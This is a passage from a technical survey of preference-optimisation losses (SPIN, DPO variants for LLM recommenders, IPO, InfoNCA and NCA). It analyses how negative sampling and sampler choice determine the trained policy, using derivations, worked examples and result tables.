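With $\beta = 0.1$ the right probabilities are 0.517, 0.289, 0.090 and 0.103, which are hard to tell apart from the reference policy's. Training has to detect that C makes up 9% of the negatives instead of 10% and then amplify the difference tenfold. A small $\beta$ therefore magnifies sampling noise along with the signal. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of C's log probability is roughly 0.45, so the estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

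Researchers disagree about whether negatives should be much worse than the positives or only slightly worse. On this account, neither rule is right in general, because how much worse they should be depends on $\beta$ and on the target. Nobody can use the formula to choose negatives, since it requires $\pi^*$, but it shows what a given choice implies.

### SPIN: a model trained against its previous version

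Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that needs only a set of demonstration answers. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the same prompts. Training then treats the demonstration as the positive, the model's answer as the negative and $\pi_t$ as the reference. The reference policy therefore always generates the negatives, and the minimiser for a round is

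$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

(The SPIN paper writes $\lambda$ for $\beta$.) Once $\pi_t = p$, the positives and negatives have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them and the model stops changing. This holds for any convex, decreasing loss. The average reward gap is zero for any new model, so by convexity the average loss is at least the loss at a gap of zero, which the unchanged model attains.

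Whether the rounds get there is another matter. Taking logs shows that each exact round multiplies the error $\log(\pi_t/p)$ by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant. With $\beta = 1$ one round is enough, and with $\beta = 2$ the error halves each time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is $-1$ and the policy swings back and forth forever, and below 0.5 the swings grow. Starting from the reference policy, C's probability should rise from 0.1 to 0.25:

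| β | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.100 | 0.471 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The SPIN paper states that the process converges to the data distribution, but when each round reaches its exact minimiser, this is true only for $\beta$ above one half. The paper does recommend a larger $\beta$ for stability as the model approaches the data. Real rounds are short and stop well before the minimiser, which probably prevents the large swings in the last row.

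In SPIN's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first two rounds added 2.7 and 1.3 points and later rounds added less, while further epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added under one point. These are early-2024 results on a small model. The advantage over fine-tuning is puzzling because supervised fine-tuning has the same minimiser, $p$. A language model computes the exact probability of the demonstration, so fine-tuning already follows the gradient of the full softmax without sampled negatives. SPIN's advantage must therefore come from how training behaves with limited data.

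At the first step, the negatives give no advantage over fine-tuning on average. All implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has the same weight. The average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$ is zero because probabilities sum to one. The negatives therefore only add noise to the fine-tuning gradient.

Pan and colleagues extend this by keeping the original reference and drawing fresh negatives from the current policy throughout training. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning plus a weak pull towards the reference. They found nearly identical win rates for the two methods, at 19.0% and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2 and 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback.

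The minimiser formula gives the stopping point exactly. Setting $q = \pi$ and solving for $\pi$ yields

$$\pi \propto p^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, C ends at 0.233, close to the 0.25 in the data. With the same loss and $\beta$ but a fixed set of negatives from the reference policy, C would reach 0.997. Refreshing the negatives prevents this extreme concentration because any response that becomes too probable is soon sampled as a negative.

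### Uniform negatives and popular items

Recommenders built on language models generate the title of the next item. Engineers usually fine-tune them on items users chose and then apply DPO with random other items as negatives. After fine-tuning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is close to $p$, so uniform negatives give

$$\pi \propto p^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

If one item is twice as likely as another in the data, it becomes 4 times as likely with $\beta = 1$ and 2,048 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

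Gao and colleagues tested for this with a cold-start task, in which the model recommends items without seeing any user history. They took 100 items from a film dataset and a book dataset and divided them into five groups by popularity. They then drew positives by popularity and negatives at random. Fine-tuning shifted the recommendations slightly towards the most popular group, and DPO then moved almost all of them into that group.

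They attribute this to the reverse KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data, whereas DPO's objective contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which they describe as mode-seeking. Three variations on their theorem test this explanation.

Drawing the negatives by popularity while keeping the reverse KL makes $q = p$. The ratio $p/q$ is then constant, so the minimiser is the reference policy for every $\beta$, with no added concentration. Dropping the reference while keeping the uniform negatives removes the KL term. The minimiser is then $p^{1/\beta}$, which still favours popular items whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

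Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, changes the optimal policy to $\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c - r)$, where $r = \log(p/q)$ and $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one item is twice as likely as the other in both the data and the reference, the odds at $\beta = 1$ are 3.6, compared with 4 under the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, they are 22, compared with 2,048.

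So the uniform negatives cause the drift, and the reverse KL makes it far worse when $\beta$ is small. The theorem assumes that the model can fit its target, and the target itself is too concentrated. The usual contrast between covering a distribution and seeking its peaks concerns models that can't fit their target, so it doesn't settle the question.

SPRec's remedy is to use the model's own recommendations as negatives. Each iteration collects these recommendations, fine-tunes the model on the positives and then runs DPO. Gao and colleagues point out that this equals DPO on uniform negatives, each with importance weight $\pi_t/q$. An ablation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model isolates the effect of the negatives. "Top three" is the share of all recommendations that went to the three most recommended items, and "hits" is the share of about 1,000 test cases with the right item in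 the top five.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning only: top three | Random negatives: top three | Self-play: top three | Fine-tuning only: hits | Random negatives: hits | Self-play: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 27.1% | 22.2% | 15.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Goodreads | 29.7% | 33.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| CDs and vinyl | 23.6% | 25.4% | 16.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Steam | 39.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 9.1% |

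Self-play negatives spread recommendations more widely than random negatives on three of four datasets. The differences in hits are ten users or fewer and could be noise. In a separate test on MovieLens, replacing a growing share of the self-play negatives with random items steadily reduced diversity and accuracy.

On MovieLens and Steam, however, random negatives reduced concentration. The formula sharpens each user's own distribution, and users with different histories have different favourites. In the cold-start task no user has a history, so the model recommends the same few items every time.

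If the fine-tuned model had already matched $p$, self-play should have changed nothing, but it reduced concentration on all four datasets. The fine-tuned model may have been more concentrated than the data, or the DPO steps may have overshot, as in the SPIN calculation. A run without the fine-tuning step is weak evidence of overshooting. On MovieLens, its top-three share fell to 8.4%, but its hits fell to 1.8% and its accuracy declined steadily during training. Self-play can't remove popularity bias that is already in $p$, and Gao and colleagues leave that problem open.

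### Several negatives: S-DPO and its successors

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, compare each positive with $K$ random negatives at once. Their loss, S-DPO, is a softmax over implicit rewards:

$$L_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(y_w)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(y_j)}}.$$

The S-DPO loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, by summing the probabilities of all rankings that put the positive first. With one negative ($K = 1$), it is the DPO loss. By the classification argument, the minimiser is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p/q)^{1/\beta}$ for every $K$, so adding negatives doesn't fix the popularity problem. Additional negatives do reduce variance and change which errors a limited model corrects first. The gradient splits its downward push among the negatives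 in proportion to $e^{\hat r_\theta}$, so hard negatives get most of the push.

S-DPO's main runs used $\beta = 1$. On LastFM, a music dataset, $\beta = 0.1$ reduced both accuracy and the share of valid answers, as one would expect when the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10. The main measure was how often the model picked the right item from a short list of candidates. On LastFM, this accuracy rose steadily between 1 and 15 negatives. The measure can't detect the distortion from uniform negatives, because $p^2$ and $p$ have the same top item. On MovieLens, S-DPO with three negatives scored 52.6%, against 49.5% for DPO with either one negative or three separate pairs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 95 users, in which case the gap would be three users.

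Averaging the negatives' rewards instead of summing their exponentials makes a much worse loss function. DMPO, another recommender method from 2024, subtracts the mean of the negatives' implicit rewards from the positive's and applies a single logistic function to the difference. Suppose the positive has an implicit reward of 0, one hard negative has 1 and two easy negatives have $-5$. The mean is $-3$, so DMPO's loss is only 0.05 even though the hard negative outranks the positive. S-DPO's loss is 1.32, and 99.5% of its downward push goes to the hard negative.

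DMPO's minimiser is also wrong. With very many negatives, setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{\hat r} \propto p/(\mu q) - 1$ for some constant $\mu$, whereas S-DPO gives $e^{\hat r} \propto p/q$. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$ and reference negatives, DMPO would give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.183, 0.427, 0.354 and 0.037.

*Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DMPO's accuracy on LastFM rose from 62.2% with one negative to 63.3% with three, then fell to 58.5% with fifteen, even though the training loss kept decreasing. During training, the share of negatives that the model rated at least about as likely as the positive grew from 6.3% to 7.6%. Hu and colleagues conclude that easy negatives dominate the gradient, which agrees with the arithmetic above. S-DPO's accuracy rose from 63.9% with one negative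 to 67.5% with nineteen, without a similar decline. LastFM has only 1,220 listening histories, a tenth of them for testing, so S-DPO's gain amounts to about four or five users.

DynamicPO keeps only the negatives to which the model assigns the highest probability, an average of 3.4 out of 15, and adjusts $\beta$ for each. With 19 negatives, it raised DMPO from 59.4% to 68.5% but S-DPO only from 67.5% to 68.4%. S-DPO gains little from this filter because its softmax already concentrates on hard negatives.

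*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tests the same losses under harder conditions, ranking the right items against the entire catalogue. It also extends S-DPO to users with several positives, using a loss that reduces exactly to S-DPO when a user has only one. The figures are NDCG in the top 20 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035. Reddit-V2 contains conversations in which people ask for recommendations.

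| Method | Goodreads, 0.5B | MovieLens, 0.5B | Reddit-V2, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit-V2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| DPO | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| DMPO | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.136 | 0.094 | 0.103 |
| S-DPO | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.169 | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.150 |

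DPO with one negative made the fine-tuned model worse in all six cases. S-DPO recovered most of the lost performance but clearly beat plain fine-tuning only once, on MovieLens with the smaller model. DPO's minimiser can't explain the drop, because it raises each user's probabilities to a power, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Variance is a likelier cause, since one random item from a catalogue of thousands is nearly always an easy negative and carries little information about the items that compete for the top 20.

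Mult-DPO did best in every column, but it also learns from several positives at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. Its accuracy on Goodreads improved further when Zhu and colleagues replaced its random negatives with items drawn from the current policy at the start of each epoch, as in SPRec.

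## IPO: an objective whose optimum depends on the sampled opponents

Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO reaches the same policy whichever pairs the raters compare. But the policy that Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) reaches depends on the sampling distribution, because IPO rewards a response for how often it beats the responses the sampler supplies. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO because DPO can overfit its labels.

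### Why IPO drops the logistic link

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ the distribution that supplies the opponents, and $\Psi$ an increasing function:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(P(y \succ y'))\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In this section, $\beta$ is defined as in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen et al.). It is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used so far, so a large value means a weak penalty.

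If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and Bradley-Terry holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, and the optimum is the same as DPO's. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the objective, while raising one from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41. At a win rate of 1 the log-odds are infinite, so the best policy gives the loser zero probability however strong the KL penalty is.

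Small datasets often produce such win rates. If the true win rate is 0.8 and three raters judge the pair, all three prefer the better response about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). DPO then keeps widening the gap until training stops. Azar and colleagues argue that methods with a separate reward model are less affected, because the reward model underfits these extreme labels and the KL penalty still has some effect.

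IPO sets $\Psi(p) = p$, so the first term is the policy's average win rate against $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{\beta}$. Suppose one of two responses always wins, and the reference policy and sampler are both uniform. IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 10$, while DPO's optimum gives it 1 in both cases. Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small softmax policies on three responses, but they didn't test IPO on a language model.

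### Deriving the minimiser

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, IPO's loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Each label pulls the gap towards a fixed margin of $\beta/2$, and the loss penalises overshooting as well as falling short. Chen and colleagues derive the minimiser as follows.

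1. Write $s_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ for the implicit reward of response $i$ and $P_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ beats $j$. If the sampler draws both responses independently from $\mu$, the average loss is proportional to $\sum_{i,j} \mu_i \mu_j P_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - \tfrac12)^2$.
2. Response $k$ contributes once as a winner and once as a loser. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_k$ to zero and dividing by $2\mu_k$ gives
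$$\sum_j \mu_j\big[P_{kj}(s_k - s_j - \tfrac12) + P_{jk}(s_k - s_j + \tfrac12)\big] = 0.$$
3. Since $P_{kj} + P_{jk} = 1$, this simplifies to $s_k = \sum_j P_{kj}\mu_j$ plus a constant that is the same for every response.

Hence

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref},k}\, e^{\beta (P\mu)_k}, \qquad (P\mu)_k = \sum_j P_{kj}\,\mu_j.$$

$(P\mu)_k$ is the average win rate of response $k$ against opponents drawn from $\mu$, with a comparison against itself counting as one half. The formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't cover best-against-worst pairs. If $\mu$ never draws some response, the loss leaves that response's probability undetermined, as DPO's loss does.

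A recommender can correct for its sampler because its target, the user's true choice probabilities, does not depend on the sampler. IPO has no such target, so someone would have to choose a distribution of opponents before importance weights could make uniformly sampled pairs count as if they came from it.

### How much the sampler matters under Bradley-Terry

If IPO were fit to a single pair, the optimal gap $s_i - s_j$ would be $P_{ij} - \tfrac12$. These target gaps don't add up across pairs the way reward differences do, even when Bradley-Terry holds. In the four-response example, the target is 0.167 for both C against B and B against A. Those two gaps add up to 0.333 for C against A, but the target for that pair is 0.300. No set of scores can meet all three targets, so IPO's optimum is a compromise that depends on how much weight $\mu$ gives each pair.

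In that example the effect is tiny. With $\beta = 4$, C's probability is 0.227 when the pairs come from the reference policy and 0.228 when they are uniform. Both are fairly close to C's probability of 0.25 under $\pi^*$ with DPO's $\beta = 1$, because near even odds a win rate rises by about a quarter of the reward difference.

The effect can be much larger when most possible responses are poor. Suppose two good responses have rewards that differ by 1, and many poor ones have rewards 5 below the second-best. The two good responses win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time against poor opponents, a gap of 0.004. Against either of the two good responses, the gap is 0.231. With $\beta = 10$, sampling almost only poor responses raises the odds of the best response over the second-best by 4%. Sampling almost only the two good responses raises those odds tenfold.

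Chen and colleagues prove a general version for Bradley-Terry preferences with a few clearly separated good responses and a long tail of bad ones. Under these conditions, moving the sampler towards higher-ranked responses always widens the gaps among the good ones, so the policy distinguishes between them better but becomes less diverse.

### A reversal with three responses

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sampler can also change which response ranks first. Suppose response 1 narrowly beats both of the others, winning 55% of judgments against response 2 and 60% against response 3, while response 2 beats response 3 in 95%. The table uses a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 10$.

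| Sampler | Win rates of 1, 2, 3 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.550, 0.633, 0.317 | 0.294 | 0.677 | 0.029 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.525, 0.515, 0.305 | 0.496 | 0.449 | 0.055 |

Response 2 owes its lead under uniform sampling to its easy wins over response 3. The difference between the first two win rates is

$$(P\mu)_1 - (P\mu)_2 = 0.05\,(\mu_1 + \mu_2) - 0.35\,\mu_3,$$

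which is positive only if response 3 makes up less than an eighth of the samples. More data or a different $\beta$ would not change the order.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show, with a computer-checked proof, that IPO with uniform pairs amounts to a probabilistic form of the Borda count (*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*). The Borda count scores each candidate by its head-to-head votes against all the others. Voting theorists know that weak candidates can change who wins under such a rule. In this example, adding near-copies of response 3 to a uniformly sampled pool has the same effect as raising $\mu_3$.

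DPO would reverse responses 1 and 2 in the same way as IPO. As explained in the section on labelled comparisons, DPO's optimum reproduces each response's average win rate against $\mu$ using a fitted Bradley-Terry model. In such a model, a response with a higher reward also has a higher average win rate. DPO therefore puts the implicit rewards in the same order as IPO does for the same $\mu$, but the gaps between them differ in size.

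This makes one of Azar and colleagues' results puzzling. In a test with four responses, IPO favoured the one that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat a single opponent 99% of the time and usually lost to the other two. Under uniform sampling, the two responses have average win rates of 0.69 and 0.50, so the exact minimisers of both objectives should favour the first. Either the sampled pairs weren't uniform or DPO's training hadn't reached its minimiser.

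### Which ranking guarantees survive

Chen and colleagues ask whether IPO meets three requirements from voting theory, assuming a uniform reference policy:

- If one response beats every other in more than half of judgments (a *Condorcet winner*), it should get the highest probability.
- Every member of the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, should get a higher probability than any outsider.
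- If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the probabilities should follow it.

For any sampler fixed in advance, some set of preferences violates all three. The sampler that ranked response 1 first above fails if response 1 beats each of the others 52.5% of the time and response 2 beats response 3 97.5% of the time. Response 2 then has an average win rate of 0.533 and response 1 only 0.510.

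A sampler chosen to suit the preferences can restore the first two. For a Condorcet winner, the sampler only needs to draw the winner almost every time, because the winner scores one half against itself and every other response scores less against it. This requires knowing the winner before collecting the comparisons. Chen and colleagues reply that a good language model already produces better responses more often than a uniform sampler would, and they leave estimating the right sampler to later work.

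Even a tailored sampler can't always restore the full ranking. Take four responses with these win rates for the row over the column:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 2 | | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | | | 0.60 |

Ranking 1 above 2 requires the sampler to draw responses 1 and 2 more than twice as often as 3 and 4. Ranking 3 above 4 requires the opposite, so no sampler makes both rankings correct.

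The choice of sampler cannot reverse the order if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as both $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The three-response example violates it because response 1 beats response 3 less often than response 2 does.

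### Repeated rounds on the model's own samples

In practice, developers often train in rounds, with each new model supplying the next round's responses. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that IPO on such data amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. If the reference policy stays fixed, a policy that no longer changes satisfies

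$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\beta P \pi}.$$

The policy is then the best reply to itself under the penalty. This is one principled way to decide which opponents should count, because $\mu$ no longer has to be chosen separately.

In the three-response example with $\beta = 10$ and a uniform start, the first round gives response 2 the highest probability, 0.68. Response 3 then makes up only 3% of the samples, so the second round gives response 1 the highest probability, 0.59. The policy settles at about 0.56, 0.40 and 0.04 for responses 1, 2 and 3.

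The policy doesn't always converge over repeated rounds. Chen and colleagues study a general version of the procedure with two parameters, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. In each round, a share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy $\pi_t$ and the rest from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$, so $\mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$. The reference policy for the round is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference and $\alpha = 1$ replaces it with the current policy. The next policy is the exact minimiser of that round's objective.

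**Oscillation.** Suppose three responses beat each other in a cycle, each winning with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are uniform. The response in the lead supplies the most samples, which helps whichever response beats it. The uniform policy is a resting point, but the rounds spiral away from it if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

For DPO the second term is 16 times as large, so oscillation begins at a quarter of the $\beta$.

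**Convergence.** For any preferences, the rounds converge to a single policy from any start if

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a cycle in which each winner takes four judgments out of five, with every sample drawn from the current policy, the thresholds are:

| Share of reference refreshed, α | IPO certain to converge below β | IPO oscillates above β | DPO oscillates above β |
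|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | never | 0 | 0 |

DPO's usual settings correspond to a $\beta$ of 10 to 33 in this convention, far above its thresholds. But stopping each round early should reduce the swings, as with SPIN.

The convergence condition is conservative. In the three-response example, it guarantees convergence only for $\beta$ below 4.3, but the rounds also converged at $\beta = 10$. When the preferences have not been measured, Chen and colleagues bound the matrix term by $(K-1)/2$, where $K$ is the number of responses. With a thousand responses and a fixed reference, this bound guarantees convergence only for $\beta\lambda$ below 0.004, which is too small to be useful in practice.

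**Collapse.** Under strongly transitive preferences the danger is that one response takes nearly all the probability. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update shows how this depends on the settings:

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,P\mu\Big).$$

Refreshing the reference with $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore has the same limit as keeping it fixed with a penalty one tenth as strong. With $\alpha = 1$ there is no such limit, and the gaps grow every round. In the opening section's four-response example with $\beta = 1$, each round adds at least 0.13 to the log odds of C over B. C overtakes B within nine rounds, and after fifty rounds it is more than 250 times as likely as B.

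Chen and colleagues give the factor that drives collapse as $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$, which suggests that less on-policy sampling would help. The extra $\lambda$ seems to be an error in the proof, because in their update rule $\beta$ multiplies all of $P\mu_t$, including the part from the fixed distribution. With $\lambda = 0$ their factor is zero, but the policy still concentrates. Their parallel theorem for DPO has $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, without the $\lambda$.

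### The HelpSteer simulations

To test whether these patterns appear beyond hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the score difference into a win rate with the logistic function. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with cycles. They ran 3,000 rounds of the update on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy.

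On the cyclic matrices, average oscillation grew with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, though the amount varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive ones, raising either setting drove the entropy of the final policy towards zero. The main plots use $\beta\lambda$ as one axis, but $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.5, so they don't show the separate effect of on-policy sampling. In separate runs that varied $\lambda$, more on-policy sampling strengthened the oscillations but slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive matrices, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse factor proportional to $\lambda$. In a further check on one matrix of each kind, Chen and colleagues estimated each win rate from only five simulated judgments and saw the same patterns.

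These simulations apply a formula and involve no language model. Each policy has four probabilities that can move independently, and each round finds the exact optimum. A real model shares parameters across prompts, is trained on a tiny fraction of its possible responses and goes through far fewer than 3,000 rounds. The cycles also come partly from the set-up, since nobody compared the responses directly and cycles can arise because an attribute was chosen at random for each pair. The 118 cases therefore don't measure how often human preferences are cyclic.

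The simulations also leave out the 2,455 matrices, about a third of the total, that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. Each of these matrices has a consistent majority ranking, but whether IPO reproduces it can depend on the sampler, as in the three-response reversal.

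## InfoNCA, NCA and KTO: losses for scored or unpaired responses

DPO and IPO learn from pairs in which one response was preferred to the other. Many datasets instead hold several scored responses to a prompt, or a single response that a user approved or rejected. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024; not the Chen and colleagues who analysed IPO's sampler) proposed two losses for scored responses, InfoNCA and NCA. InfoNCA reaches the intended optimum whatever distribution the responses come from. NCA also controls the absolute level of the implicit rewards, but minimising it does not give the intended optimum when there are few responses per prompt.

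### InfoNCA's soft labels

Suppose a prompt comes with $K$ responses and their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. One could pair the best response with one of the others and run DPO, but this throws away the remaining responses and the sizes of the reward gaps. InfoNCA turns the rewards into *soft labels* and trains a softmax over the implicit rewards to match them:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad L_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K w_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{\hat r_\theta(y_j)}}.$$

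The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the labels favour the best response, and $\beta$ is again the multiplier inside the implicit reward.

Each label is the probability that a response came from $\pi^*$, given that one candidate did and the rest came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the same kind of classification task that the recommenders use. The probability for response $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z$, and $Z$ cancels when the probabilities are normalized. They can therefore be computed from the rewards, even though nobody can sample from $\pi^*$.

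For any set of responses, the loss is smallest when the softmax equals the labels, which means $\hat r_\theta(y_i) = r_i/\alpha + C$ for some constant $C$. A single function, $r/\alpha$ plus a constant per prompt, achieves this on every set. The minimiser is therefore the same for any $K$ of at least two and any proposal distribution that covers the responses.

Estimating $Z$ from a few responses doesn't move the minimum of the loss for a set of responses. The exact objective weights each response by $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z$, and the practical loss replaces $Z$ with the sum of $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ over the $K$ responses. This multiplies the loss for the whole set by a positive number, which only changes how much the set counts.

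The argument depends on accurate scores. Suppose the true reward gap between C and A is $\log 4 = 1.386$, and scoring errors add or subtract 1 with equal probability. C's label is then either 0.92 or 0.60. The average is 0.76, which gives odds of 3.1 instead of 4. With three or more responses, such averaged labels may not fit any single set of implicit rewards, in which case the proposal distribution matters again.

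The minimising policy is $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, so the strength of the KL penalty is effectively $\alpha\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for $\beta = 1$, but their default settings are $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$, which makes the penalty 0.0001. With such a small $\alpha$, a lead of half a point on a ten-point scale gives odds of $e^{50}$, so the labels put nearly all their weight on the top-scoring response. InfoNCA is then S-DPO with that response as the positive, and for $K = 2$ it is DPO.

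### NCA and its bias at small K

Like DPO, InfoNCA depends only on differences between implicit rewards, so all of them can fall together. NCA tries to prevent this by judging each response separately. Did it come from $\pi^*$ or from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$? This is binary noise-contrastive estimation, which word2vec simplified, applied to whole responses:

$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K \Big[w_i \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_i)\big) + \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

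The first term raises each response in proportion to its label, and the second lowers all of them equally. If the weights used the true $Z$ and the responses came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the minimiser would be $e^{\hat r} = \pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}} = e^{r/\alpha}/Z$. This fixes the constant that InfoNCA leaves undetermined.

In practice $Z$ has to come from the same $K$ responses, and this time the error does matter. The minimiser of the practical loss follows in three steps:

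1. Draw the $K$ responses independently from $q$. A given response $y$ then appears $K q(y)$ times per set on average.
2. Let $\bar w(y)$ be its average label when it appears. Its terms add up to $-K q(y)\,\bar w(y)\log\sigma(\hat r) - q(y)\log\sigma(-\hat r)$.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{\hat r(y)} = K\,\bar w(y)$.

Take the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, $e^{r/\alpha}$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 1, and two candidates from the reference policy. When C is one candidate, the other is A, B, C or D with probability 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and C's label is 4/5, 4/6, 1/2 or 4/5. The average is 0.73, so $e^{\hat r} = 1.46$ and C's probability rises from 0.1 to only 0.146. The same calculation for the other responses and for larger $K$ gives:

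| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| NCA, K = 2 | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.146 | 0.084 |
| NCA, K = 4 | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.187 | 0.074 |
| NCA, K = 10 | 0.335 | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.067 |
| NCA, K = 100 | 0.315 | 0.375 | 0.247 | 0.063 |
| InfoNCA, any K (the intended optimum) | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |

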